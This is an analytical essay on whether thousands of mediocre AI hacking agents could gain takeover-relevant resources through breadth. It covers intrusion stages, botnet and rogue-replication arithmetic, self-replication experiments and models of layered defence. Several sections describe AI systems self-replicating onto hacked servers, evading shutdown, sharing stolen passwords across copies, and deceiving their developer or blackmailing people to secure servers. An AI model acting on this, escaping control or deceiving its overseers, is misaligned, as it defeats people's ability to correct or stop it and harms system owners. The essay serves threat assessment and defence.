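# Whether many shallow AI cyberattacks can replace a few expert intrusions

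## The question and how a break-in proceeds

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, control, copy or damage computer systems without their owner's permission. For decades people directed these attacks by hand, using tools to repeat the simple steps. AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task, runs commands and reacts to the results, can now do much of this work. One fear about advanced AI is that such a system, acting on its own or for a small group, could take power by using cyberattacks to gain computers to run on, money, secrets, or control of systems that other people depend on. A single agent may be a mediocre attacker, but thousands of copies can run at once. The question is whether they could gain enough access through breadth, which means attacking very many targets with the same or lightly varied methods and keeping access to any they get into. The alternative is that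 the decisive systems can be taken only through depth, which means carrying one intrusion through to control of a chosen, defended system, and that no number of shallow attempts can replace it.

### One intrusion, from scan to alarm

Break-ins tend to follow a similar course. The arms maker Lockheed Martin divides it into seven stages, and *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, lists 15 "tactics" for attacks on company networks (*Updates*, 2026). Six simpler stages are enough for a question about numbers: finding exposed systems, getting a foothold, raising privileges, moving through the network, reaching the goal, and staying unnoticed throughout.

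In July 2024 intruders went through most of these steps at a large US federal agency. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, investigated and later published an account. The case is useful because very little in it was unusual.

The intruders began by running an off-the-shelf vulnerability scanner on the agency's public-facing machines. It found a server running GeoServer, a program for publishing map data, with a flaw that had become public on June 30. The flaw let anyone on the internet run commands on the server without logging in. This kind of scanning hardly depends on the victim, because the same scan works on any address and scanning another address takes almost no extra work. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, attackers now start scanning for a new flaw within minutes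 of its announcement.

On July 11, eleven days after the disclosure, the intruders used the flaw to gain a foothold, the first working access to one machine or account inside an organisation. On July 24 they used the same flaw on a second GeoServer, which the agency had not fixed either, though it was still within the deadline that federal rules allowed. This stage is also easy to repeat, because an exploit (the input or code that takes advantage of a flaw) will usually work on any other machine with the same flaw unless the victim has installed the fix.

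A foothold often comes with few rights. The intruders held accounts that existed only to run web services, so they tried to gain more powerful ones with a public tool for exploiting a 2016 Linux flaw. They did raise their privileges at some point, though CISA could not establish how. Tools for this step are generic, and an attacker can try many of them with little effort. Whether one works depends on the machine, its software versions and how its administrators maintain it.

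The next stage was lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. For two weeks the intruders scanned the agency's internal systems and tried to guess passwords. They got from the first GeoServer to a web server and from there to a database server. According to MITRE ATT&CK, an attacker at this stage often has to explore the network to find the target, then pass through several systems and accounts to reach it. The effort required starts to depend on the victim here, because attackers can reuse password guessing in many places but have to map each agency's network separately.

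The intruders' goal is unclear. CISA's list of their techniques includes no theft and no damage. They had reached a database server and looked through its directories and its list of powerful accounts. To go further, an intruder has to know which data, account or machine matters and what to do with it, and that knowledge is specific to each victim. Even thieves who only want money face this problem. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that stealing bank passwords is easy but turning them into money is hard, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers. Thieves are limited by the number of people willing to receive the money and pass it on.

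The intruders had to stay unnoticed throughout, and they did so for three weeks, helped by gaps in the agency's monitoring. On July 15, four days in, the agency's security software flagged one of their tools on the first GeoServer. Staff could have caught them then, but nobody saw the alert. The web server had no such software. Staff reacted only on July 31, when the software flagged a suspicious file on the database server.

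Three weeks undetected is not unusual. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a yearly summary of investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports a median time before discovery of 14 days, and 122 days for espionage. But attacking many targets makes hiding harder. As Herley notes, an attack that reaches millions is difficult to miss, and it alerts every defender at once.

Herley also defines the distinction between cheap and costly stages exactly. An attack scales if doubling the number of people attacked raises the total cost very little. Attacks that take effort for each victim do not scale, and he includes most attacks that use knowledge of the target among them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of pet names. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs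 costs far more than the information is worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who puts in work for each victim therefore has to choose victims of above-average value. This is one reason why deep intrusions have been aimed at valuable targets.

### The ways in

The GeoServer flaw was a known vulnerability, meaning a publicly disclosed software flaw, usually with a patch (the maker's correction) that some owners have not installed. NIST's *patch management* (2016), a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes patches as often "the only fully effective solution" to such flaws. Owners are slow to install them, and getting slower. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites figures from Verizon's yearly breach report in which the time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43, while the typical organisation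 faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before. Both times are much longer than the eleven days the GeoServer intruders needed.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has had time to patch it. One group that Mandiant tracks used a zero-day in a Dell product for recovering virtual machines when no fix existed for customers to install. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days in use by attackers during 2025, against 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These are few compared with all known flaws, but Kutscher estimates that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before the patch comes out, so even an owner who patches on the day of release will sometimes be too late.

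Other openings involve no faulty code. A misconfiguration is an insecure setting, such as an administration page that anyone on the internet can open with the default password. NIST defines the term more broadly, as any incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. Accidental exposure of information is a similar problem, and it happens even to experts. In May 2026 an automated search tool found just under a gigabyte of apparently sensitive information from CISA in a public code repository, according to Security Management's *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from Own Data Breach*.

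A stolen credential is a real user's password, or another token that proves identity, that an attacker has obtained. An attacker might call a company's help desk, pose as an employee who has lost a phone, and talk the staff into resetting the login. The attacker can then sign in as that employee, and the login looks like an ordinary user's.

Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Mandiant's cases give almost the same share, 32%, followed by voice phishing (deception by telephone) at 11%. SecurityWeek reports that stolen credentials accounted for 9% in Mandiant's data. All these percentages count only successful break-ins. The argument that many shallow attacks can replace a few expert intrusions depends on how many attempts fail and how attackers get into well-defended targets,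 and these figures measure neither.

### Why AI raises the question

Training a human expert takes years, and an expert can give full attention to only a few intrusions at a time. Running another copy of an AI agent takes computing time. The copies can work in parallel, and each can immediately share what it learns, such as a product's default password, with all the others. AI might also shift the line Herley drew. His argument about the dogs' names depends on the effort needed to find them, and a language model that reads public profiles could greatly reduce that effort.

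Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind see the main danger in AI reducing the time, money or rare skill that some stages of an attack require. They look for the bottleneck in each type of attack, the stage that gives attackers the most trouble. This is useful for thinking about breadth, because speeding up a stage that was already easy changes little. An agent that could easily find its way through unfamiliar networks would therefore matter far more than one that scans faster, since scanning took little time or money even before language models existed.

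AI systems vary enormously in hacking skill. CSIS describes criminals whose AI-written code contains serious errors that the less skilled among them cannot spot. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026 but withheld from general release, produced working exploits in 72.4% of attempts during testing and found thousands of serious zero-days. Some real operations already fall between these extremes. In one, according to Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work against roughly thirty targets. "Mediocre" therefore describes only some agents at a particular time. Someone who controlled thousands of copies of an expert system could carry out expert intrusions against many targets at once.

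A thousand copies of one AI agent, however, might amount to far fewer than a thousand real tries, because they share the same training and habits. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that today's mass attacks, such as worms, typically all fail or all succeed against a given target because each one tries the same thing. An attacker's chances depend on the number of independent attempts, meaning attempts that differ enough that the failure of one is little evidence about the next. Lohn asks what would happen if AI supplied that variety or could learn from its failures.

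### Two positions

On one view, enough attempts will find enough poorly defended targets. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that agents "do not need to be expert hackers to be effective attackers". They lose little when an attempt fails, can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, and can profit even from a low success rate. Much of the world runs on neglected software that was never worth a skilled attacker's time. Zhuo and colleagues also expect broad attacks to become deep ones as well, as agents that get in somewhere adapt to what they find and move on to more sensitive systems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on the organisations most exposed to this, the "trailing-edge" ones that lag behind the big technology companies.

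The opposing view is that shallow attacks don't get into the systems that matter. Important systems have several layers of defence and staff who watch for intruders, and their owners expect somebody to get a foothold. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), a paper on automated network defence, assumes a first breach and has the defender contain the intruder before any data leaves. Lohn's calculations support this view, since they show that a few more or slightly better defences can offset an exponential increase in independent attempts. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* likewise expects AI to help attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term, and identifies detection as a growing advantage for defenders. Lohn is less confident in layered defence than his calculations might suggest. A few months earlier, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy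 at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he had warned that adaptive attackers working at scale could break it.

The two camps are partly talking about different attackers. Zhuo and colleagues have in mind an attacker who wants as much money as possible from a large population and does not care who pays. An attacker who needs one particular system may get no closer to it by breaking into ten thousand others.

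### The order in which to judge the claim

The goal therefore has to come first. Some goals are pooled, so any sufficiently large set of compromised machines would serve; raw computing power is an example. Others are single-target goals, such as obtaining a certain laboratory's internal files, and require access to one particular system or one of very few. Once the goal is fixed, one can work out how much more attempts help, which depends on the chance that each succeeds and on how independent they are. Past mass exploitation campaigns, which used one weakness against every reachable system that had it, provide a check on this calculation because they show how many machines such methods reached and whose they were. The next question is how many of those footholds led to anything valuable and how much skilled work that took. AI's own record is best considered last, because it is short and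 changes by the month, and because only comparison with the human record can show whether an AI-run campaign did anything that ordinary criminals with ordinary tools had not done before.

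## Deciding what a takeover would have to break into

Pooled and single-target goals differ mainly in whether the attacker can choose among targets. Someone who wants ten thousand machines for sending spam can take the easiest ten thousand out of hundreds of millions. Someone who wants a particular developer's model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model), or control of a particular power grid or weapons system, can't switch to an easier target if the owner patches quickly and watches for intruders.

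Many goals fall in between. An attacker who would accept any one of fifty big banks has more choice than one who needs a particular bank, but even the easiest of the fifty is a hardened target, meaning a system behind several working defences, with staff who watch for intruders. How hard the attack is therefore depends on both the number of acceptable targets and how weak the weakest of them are.

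Four goals that come up in arguments about AI takeover seem to be pooled, meaning that small gains from many attacks add up. They are computing power to run copies of the AI, money, places to hide, and widespread disruption. These goals need different kinds of machine. Almost anything with an internet connection can help flood a website with traffic, and any server with a large disk can store an inactive copy of a model. Running a copy usually takes specialised AI chips, which most machines don't have.

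Criminals can steal small sums from very many people, if they can solve the cash-out problem that Herley described, but the largest hauls come from single victims. In February 2025, North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange, Bybit. Hacked machines can supply computing power, but the leading AI companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, so nobody can run those models on hacked machines without first getting the weights out, which requires breaking into a specific target. Only "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights, avoid this step.

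### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that very many copies of an AI could overpower humanity even if no copy were cleverer than a person. Karnofsky sets aside why AI systems would want to do this. He assumes that they coordinate against humans and that each can do whatever a skilled person could do remotely from a computer.

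Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could run many copies of it. Using a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine, until there were billions.

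Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off their servers. He thinks the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers safely. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting it for them, or deceive the company that runs them so that its servers appear to be doing the company's work while running the AIs' own. He thinks a fairly modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs.

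Hacking plays a smaller part in this argument than its conclusion might suggest. The AIs might look for security holes in one particular target, the servers of the company that already runs them. They might also infiltrate computer systems all over the world, but mostly after they have a headquarters. Nearly all the initial copies run on the developer's own hardware. Karnofsky also treats the copies as experts, comparing them to highly paid scientists, engineers and traders. His argument therefore supports the claim that a vast number of experts with a vast amount of hardware would be dangerous, but it gives much less support to the idea that many shallow attacks could get an AI that hardware in the first place.

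### Rogue replication and what it needs

An AI without its developer's hardware would have to run on other people's. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, described this possibility and called it rogue replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's threat model as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's work, divides the ability to replicate in this way into making money, acquiring computing power, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the resulting copies a "shadow population". They keep using resources and acting without oversight after an organisation believes it has shut its agents down, and no single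 party can switch them all off.

A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, would be a more capable system of this kind, able to run a whole campaign against well-defended networks for weeks or months without human direction and with at least the skill of a professional criminal gang. A HACCA with no operator would need machines to run on and software to keep them working. Its copies would have to coordinate, and they would need a continuing supply of computing power and money because owners and police would keep taking both away. They would also have to hide, or at least recover faster than defenders could remove them, and over longer periods adapt as defences changed.

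Many shallow break-ins help with only some of this. Someone with hundreds of stolen cloud accounts can lose a few every day and replace them with more stolen accounts. But more break-ins don't make it easier to rent servers as a paying customer, which means passing identity checks or finding a person or a stolen identity to pass them. They also don't make it easier to launder stolen money, which is of little use until it is laundered.

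Parts of the process already work in tests. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told AI agents to break into a test server and set up a working copy of a model there. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a single A100 data-centre chip, did so in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In a separate trial, it copied itself to three more machines, one after another, across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, but it installed an open-weight model because it had no access to its own weights.

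The researchers made the targets easy. Each server had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details where the agent could find them, and the researchers gave the agents the address to attack. The results also provide little evidence about whether an AI would try this unprompted. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which measured a rise in replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests.

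### What large botnets could do

People have already built huge botnets, which are sets of hacked devices that one operator controls remotely. The Mirai botnet, which appeared in 2016, got into devices by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. At its peak it had about 600,000 devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and home routers. Its users flooded targets with traffic. In October 2016, one such attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and other big sites unreachable for many people for several hours.

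Conficker was larger. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it began spreading through Windows computers in 2008. Estimates of its size run to several million machines, and some exceed ten million. They vary widely because investigators counted internet addresses, and one machine can use several addresses or share one with others. Conficker's operators did little with the machines they infected. In 2009 they used some of them to install a spam program and sell fake antivirus software.

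These machines suited goals that pool many small contributions, such as generating traffic, sending spam and committing small frauds. They would have been nearly useless for running a modern AI. A model like the one that fits on Palisade's single A100 needs tens of gigabytes of fast memory, and a security camera has a tiny fraction of that.

An AI could still act through the weaker machines. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm driven by a language model and released it into an isolated network of 33 machines, five of which they designated as having AI chips. On a machine without a chip, the worm ran a small program that sent prompts to a model elsewhere and acted on the responses. In the main runs, a shared pool of 30 chips outside the test network did the computing. A botnet of cameras and old PCs could likewise give an AI many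 points to attack from and make its traffic harder to trace, but the number of copies of the model that can run at once depends on the AI chips available.

### How many copies hacked servers could run

This rough calculation uses assumed numbers to illustrate the scale. Suppose an attacker compromises 100,000 servers, 1% of which have four AI chips each. The attacker then has 1,000 useful servers and 4,000 chips. If the attacker still controls half of those chips after a month, and one copy of the AI needs eight chips, the remaining 2,000 chips would run 250 copies.

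Because the inputs are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any one of them makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten. The inputs with the widest plausible ranges matter most.

| Assumption changed | Copies after a month |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| 0.1% of servers have AI chips, instead of 1% | 25 |
| Half of the servers lost every 14 days, instead of every month | 113 |
| One chip per copy, instead of eight | 2,000 |
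| 64 chips per copy, instead of eight | 31 |

The number of chips needed per copy varies most, but an attacker can choose it by choosing a model. Air and colleagues ran their smaller models on one A100 and their largest on two H100s, a newer chip. A model with ten trillion parameters, compressed to four bits each, would take up five terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 63 of them. Smaller models are less skilled, but an attacker can run more copies of them on the same chips. They also let one chip serve several agents at once. Guan and colleagues found that their newer chips could handle about six requests in parallel, so 2,000 such chips could handle around 12,000 requests at a time.

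The share of hacked servers that have AI chips is harder for an attacker to change, and it is probably the input that matters most for any given model. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue and typical prices that 15 to 20 million data-centre chips shipped over four years, most of them large enough to run their worm's model. The 4,000 chips in the sum would be only about one in every 4,000 or 5,000 of these, but most AI chips sit in the data centres of large companies, and a mediocre attacker could use only those in servers it can reach and break into. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable chips, and that finding vulnerable ones is probably the main bottleneck for self-replication outside the laboratory. Neither paper measures that fraction. Five of the 33 machines in the worm experiment, about 15%, had AI chips by design,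 and every machine on that network had at least one flaw and no active defence.

Getting into a suitable server doesn't guarantee a working copy either. When Guan and colleagues tested that step separately, on machines with real chips attached, 69% of 32 attempts succeeded. Applying that rate would reduce the total from 250 copies to about 170.

Holding half the servers for a month may also be optimistic. The median time before discovery in Kutscher's figures was 14 days. If discovery always meant losing the machine, and losses came at a steady rate, only 23% would be left after 30 days. That median leaves out intrusions that stayed hidden or were never investigated. But heavy use of expensive chips is harder to overlook than a quiet spying program, because it slows down the owner's work and may appear on a cloud bill.

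Air and colleagues cite an older median detection time of 10 days and point out that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so copies could multiply faster than people respond. That is true while there are vulnerable servers left to find. Afterwards, the attacker has to keep replacing lost servers. If half drop out each month, the attacker must add about 23 a day to keep 1,000 AI servers. If only 1% of servers have the necessary chips, the attacker must break into roughly 2,300 new servers every day.

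#### Scattered chips

The sum also leaves out the delay between servers. If a copy needs eight chips and each server has four, every copy has to run across two servers, which may be in different countries. Data moves much more slowly over the internet than between chips in one server. If a message takes 25 milliseconds each way, the copy waits at least 50 milliseconds for each step of its output, which limits one agent to roughly 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. For a copy that uses 64 chips spread over 16 servers, the limit falls to about 2.5 tokens a second. Clever software can raise these limits somewhat, and the servers can work on several tasks in turn, but each agent still works slowly.

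Losing servers also does more damage when a copy depends on several machines. If each server has a one in two chance of surviving a month, independently of the others, a given pair has a one in four chance of surviving intact, and a given group of 16 has a one in 65,536 chance. The attacker would constantly have to regroup the surviving servers and copy weights to the replacements.

Better models run well on chips that sit together in one data centre, so hacked computers scattered across many places are less useful for running them. The owners of these clusters have good reason to watch who uses them. An attacker who needs a whole cluster has moved partway from a pooled goal towards a single-target one.

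Small models might make home computers matter more than servers. Air and colleagues note that their two smaller successful models could run on high-end consumer graphics cards. If a botnet as big as Conficker held five million home PCs, 1% of them had such a card, and half remained after a month, it could run 25,000 copies of a small model. Many of the PCs would be switched off at night, and owners might notice their games stuttering. Even so, this is a hundred times the original answer, though the copies would be far less skilled.

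#### Renting instead of stealing

Air and colleagues put the rental price of an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, so 2,000 chips would cost about $1.4 million to $2.9 million a month. An attacker who could steal and launder money might do better to rent chips. The $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit would pay for 2,000 chips for more than forty years. The thieves could not spend all of it freely, and a provider can cut off a customer it suspects. But the comparison shows how one deep intrusion can be worth more computing power than 100,000 shallow ones.

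### Survival, nuisance or takeover

*The AI Risk Spectrum* calls autonomous replication an existential risk. The survey argues that once an AI can replicate reliably, shutting down servers or monitoring its use stops working, so humans could lose control permanently. It adds that the copies might come to favour survival and spread over human values. The claim about losing control is plausible for an open-weight model. Some agents in Palisade's tests worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, instead of copying the weights from the first machine. An AI of this kind has little need to hide its weights, but it has to preserve its instructions and enough access to start again.

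But a program can be very hard to eradicate without having any power over the people trying to remove it. Conficker stayed on large numbers of machines for years after its operators had mostly stopped using it. A rogue AI could persist in a similar way, with police and companies removing copies about as fast as new ones appeared. It would be expensive and unpleasant, as cybercrime is now.

Karnofsky answers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI of their own by saying, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." By that test, hacked computing falls far short. His argument starts from several hundred million copies, about a million times as many as the 250 in the sum. Even if an attacker took all 20 million chips in Guan and colleagues' upper estimate, those chips would run only 2.5 million copies at eight chips each. The world's chip supply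 will grow and models may need fewer chips, but everyone else will have more chips too. To reach the scale that worries Karnofsky, a rogue population would need a large share of the world's AI hardware, and most of that hardware has owners who can tell when it stops working for them.

The leading developers also seem to treat replication as less decisive than they once did. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. Both companies have an interest in releasing models, so their choices are weak evidence about how dangerous replication is.

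The quality of the copies matters more than whether there are 250 or 2,000. A few hundred copies of an expert system working day and night would amount to a large, skilled hacking team. They could attack another exchange or try to steal the weights of a stronger model, and use what they stole to grow. The same chips running a mediocre system would mostly produce more shallow attempts. Pooled goals can therefore give a capable AI a base for deep intrusions, but not the skill to carry them out.

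Of the goals that many shallow attacks could achieve together, widespread disruption could do the most direct harm. Guan and colleagues cite damages of over $10 billion from NotPetya, a destructive worm released in 2017, but the attack did not give its makers control of the companies it hit. Disruption can weaken a government or an army at a critical moment, which helps someone who already has the means to replace it. An AI whose only assets were hacked servers would still need those means, whether from human allies, weapons or control of particular systems that its opponents depend on.

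## Working out what more attempts buy

If one attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but a thousand identical attempts may do no better than the first. Whether attempts are independent matters both for one well-defended target and for a large population of weak ones, though the consequences differ.

### One defended target

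Lohn's simplest model has a single target with n defences, such as passwords, firewalls, virus scanners and restricted permissions. An attempt gets in only if all of them fail. Suppose each fails with probability p, and the failure of one is no evidence about the next. All n then fail together with probability p^n, so a single attempt is stopped with probability 1 − p^n. If the attacker makes N independent attempts, the chance L that at least one gets in is:

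L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

While L is small, it is roughly N times p^n, so doubling the number of attempts about doubles the risk, while each extra defence multiplies it by p.

Lohn considers weak defences that each fail 43% of the time. Ten of them together let through about one attempt in 4,600, so five attempts have roughly a 0.1% chance of causing a breach. If an attacker made a million attempts, about 216 would get through. With 25 defences, the chance of a breach from a million attempts would fall back to about 0.1%. Having two and a half times as many defences therefore offsets a 200,000-fold increase in attempts.

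This is the best mathematical reason to doubt that many attempts can replace skill against a hardened target. The argument is much weaker for systems with few defences. Lohn notes that an exposed web service may have little more than a firewall and a check on what users type in. Two defences that each fail 43% of the time would let through 18% of attempts. Adding more defences also has a drawback, because many of them slow down the people who use the system.

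In Lohn's second model, each defence only delays intruders, which gives the defender time to find and remove them. If getting past a defence takes as long as the defender typically needs to notice an intruder, the intruder has a 37% chance of passing each defence undiscovered. About twenty defences are then enough to hold off millions of attacks.

If AI speeds up both sides equally, each intrusion has the same chance as before, though attackers can fit more intrusions into a month. But if attackers became twice as fast and defenders stayed the same, an intrusion's chance of passing twenty defences would be about 22,000 times higher. Lohn is unsure which side AI will speed up more. Some parts of an attack may not get much faster, because scanning is already automated, a phishing message has to wait for somebody to open it, and intruders often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

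### Attackers who learn

In these two models, attackers learn nothing from failure. In Lohn's third model, an attacker who has found a way past one defence can keep using it while working on the next. If there are ten defences and each fails 43% of the time, an attacker who starts afresh after every failure would fail about 4,600 times on average before getting past them all, while an attacker who learns would fail about 13 times. With 25 defences, the figures are about 1.5 billion and 33.

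The target's safety depends on detecting attackers before they get in. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers each try to get through 15 defences. Each attempt on a defence has a 5% chance of breaking it and a 5% chance of being detected, and a detected attacker has to start again. Lohn calculates that the chance of even one attacker getting through is under 5%.

That figure is too low, because the formula assumes that every attacker needs the average number of failed attempts, 285. The attackers who get in are the lucky ones who need far fewer. At each defence, an attacker has about a 51% chance of breaking through before being caught. The chance of doing this 15 times in a row is about 1 in 22,000. Out of 100,000 attackers, four or five should succeed, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%.

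Lohn's general conclusion holds after this correction, because each extra defence still roughly halves the number of attackers who get through. With 22 defences instead of 15, the risk falls below 5%. But the risk is very sensitive to the chance of detection. If the chance of detecting each attempt were 2.5% instead of 5%, about 19 of the 100,000 attackers would get past all 22 defences. An alert that nobody reads, like the one at the federal agency in July 2024, does not count as detection here.

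In the corrected model, an attacker who can break a defence on one attempt in ten instead of one in twenty is almost 700 times as likely to get through 22 defences, with detection still at 5%. Doubling the success rate of each attempt therefore helps about as much as having 700 times as many attackers. The more skilled attacker breaks each defence sooner and gives the defender fewer chances to notice.

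### Assumptions that could fail

All these results depend on the defences failing independently, but real defences often share a weakness. An administrator's stolen login may get an intruder past the firewall, the permissions and the software that detects unusual behaviour, because all three are set up to let administrators through. If one attempt in 100,000 finds a shortcut like this, a million attempts would find about ten, and it would hardly matter whether the target had 10 defences or 25. The attacker's odds depend on the number of defences they have to beat separately, which is probably much smaller than the number of security products the owner has bought.

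Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, since defenders might be listening and fix whatever had been broken. This is reasonable for rival criminals but not for copies of one AI with a common goal, and copies of Guan and colleagues' worm shared stolen passwords. If attackers shared everything and the defender repaired nothing, the group would need only about 300 attempts in total to get through Lohn's 15 defences. An attacker makes about 20 attempts on average before being caught, so this would take about 15 attackers working one after another.

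Repair prevents this. Lohn assumes that defenders who catch an attacker can tell from their logs which defences the attacker broke, and that they fix all of them. A patch or a new password also shuts out every other attacker using the same hole, and the model leaves out this benefit to the defender. But it also leaves out the time that repairs take. Staff can reset a password in minutes, whereas patches often take weeks, and other copies could use the hole in the meantime.

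### Many targets of unequal strength

An attacker with a pooled goal doesn't need to beat any particular target. Suppose there are 100,000 targets, and each attempt has a 0.1 chance of success against the 1% that are soft, a 0.001 chance against the 9% that are harder, and a one-in-a-million chance against the remaining 90%. These shares and probabilities are invented to show how the results depend on the mix of targets.

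| Independent attempts on each target | Breaches among the 1,000 softest | Among the 9,000 in the middle | Among the 90,000 hardest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9 | 0.09 | 109 |
| 10 | 651 | 90 | 1 | 742 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 857 | 9 | 1,866 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,691 | 90 | 6,781 |

Making 100 attempts on each target instead of one produces 17 times as many breaches, almost all of them in the softest and middle groups. This works well for an attacker who wants as many machines as possible. For an attacker who needs one particular hard target, it raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in 10,000. An attacker who would accept any of the 90,000 hard targets can expect to breach nine of them, so the number of acceptable targets matters a great deal.

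If the attempts are fully correlated, so that each target either falls to the first attempt or resists them all, a hundred attempts give the same 109 breaches as one. Attempts by copies of one AI agent would probably be somewhere between fully correlated and independent. If a hundred copies had only ten distinct approaches among them, the attacker could expect about 742 breaches.

Failures can also be correlated across targets. If the 9,000 targets in the middle group all run the same program, an attacker may get into none of them for years and then into all of them on the day somebody finds a flaw in it. The average could still be nine per attempt, but it would be a poor guide to any given day's result.

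#### Why the gains slow down

AI researchers have found the same effect when a model tries a problem many times. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) looked at language models' repeated attempts at 128 maths problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with more attempts. The average of that chance over all the problems fell much more slowly, following a power law in which each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the remaining failures by the same factor.

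The average improves slowly because of a small share of problems on which the model almost never succeeds. If the chances of success on different problems are spread evenly down to zero, ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many problems unsolved. If more of the problems have chances near zero, the improvement is slower. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law and uses it to calculate how many problems a model solves for a given cost.

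The worm experiment gives some idea of how more attempts affect break-ins. Guan and colleagues found that 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. If every machine had been equally hard and the attempts independent, five attempts on each would have opened about 31 of the 33. But after seven days of retries by many copies, the worm had taken control of 23 machines on average, and its spread had slowed as the harder machines were left.

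The reasons for failure suggest when retrying helps. In two-thirds of the failures, the worm had found the right flaw and chosen a suitable attack but made a mistake carrying it out, such as a syntax error, which another try may well avoid. But some machines could be opened only with a password stored on another machine, and until the worm found that password, further attempts were likely to fail.

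### What the attempts cost

Each attempt by an AI agent costs a small amount of money. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured what agents spent on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking exercises from professional-level competitions. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of them at $1.16 per solved exercise. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. Raising the limit helped much less on a defensive task, investigating records of past attacks, where doubling it from $2.10 to $4.20 raised DeepSeek's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

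Every Cybench exercise has a solution, but an attacker on the internet also pays for searches that find nothing. Suppose each attempt on the 100,000 targets costs $1. The first attempt on every target costs $100,000, or about $920 per breach. The next 99 attempts on every target cost $9.9 million, or about $5,600 per additional breach. An attacker who wants money will stop when another breach costs more than it earns.

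An attacker will usually do better by trying a new target than by retrying the same one. One attempt on each of 100,000 targets gives 109 breaches, while 100 attempts on each of 1,000 targets chosen at random gives about 19. Shallow attacks on many targets therefore make sense for an attacker who doesn't care which ones are breached. Attackers who use stolen computing power still have to choose between targets, because a chip that is busy with one can't be used on another.

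#### Finding victims worth the effort

Researching each victim does not scale, in Herley's terms, so it is profitable only when the victims are worth well above the average. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker can find such victims only if value is both visible from outside and concentrated in a few people. Wealth is very concentrated, and fewer than 2% of people in the US have more than the average. A targeted attacker seeking money will ignore almost everyone else, which helps explain why so many people with poor security are never robbed.

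Even a rich person may be impossible to rob. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley calls a target viable if attacking it would bring a profit, and examines what happens when such targets are rare. Attacking everyone pays only if the share of viable targets is greater than C/(G + C), where C is the cost of an attack and G is the net gain from a successful one. If 1% of people are viable, a successful attack must net more than 99 times the cost of an attack.

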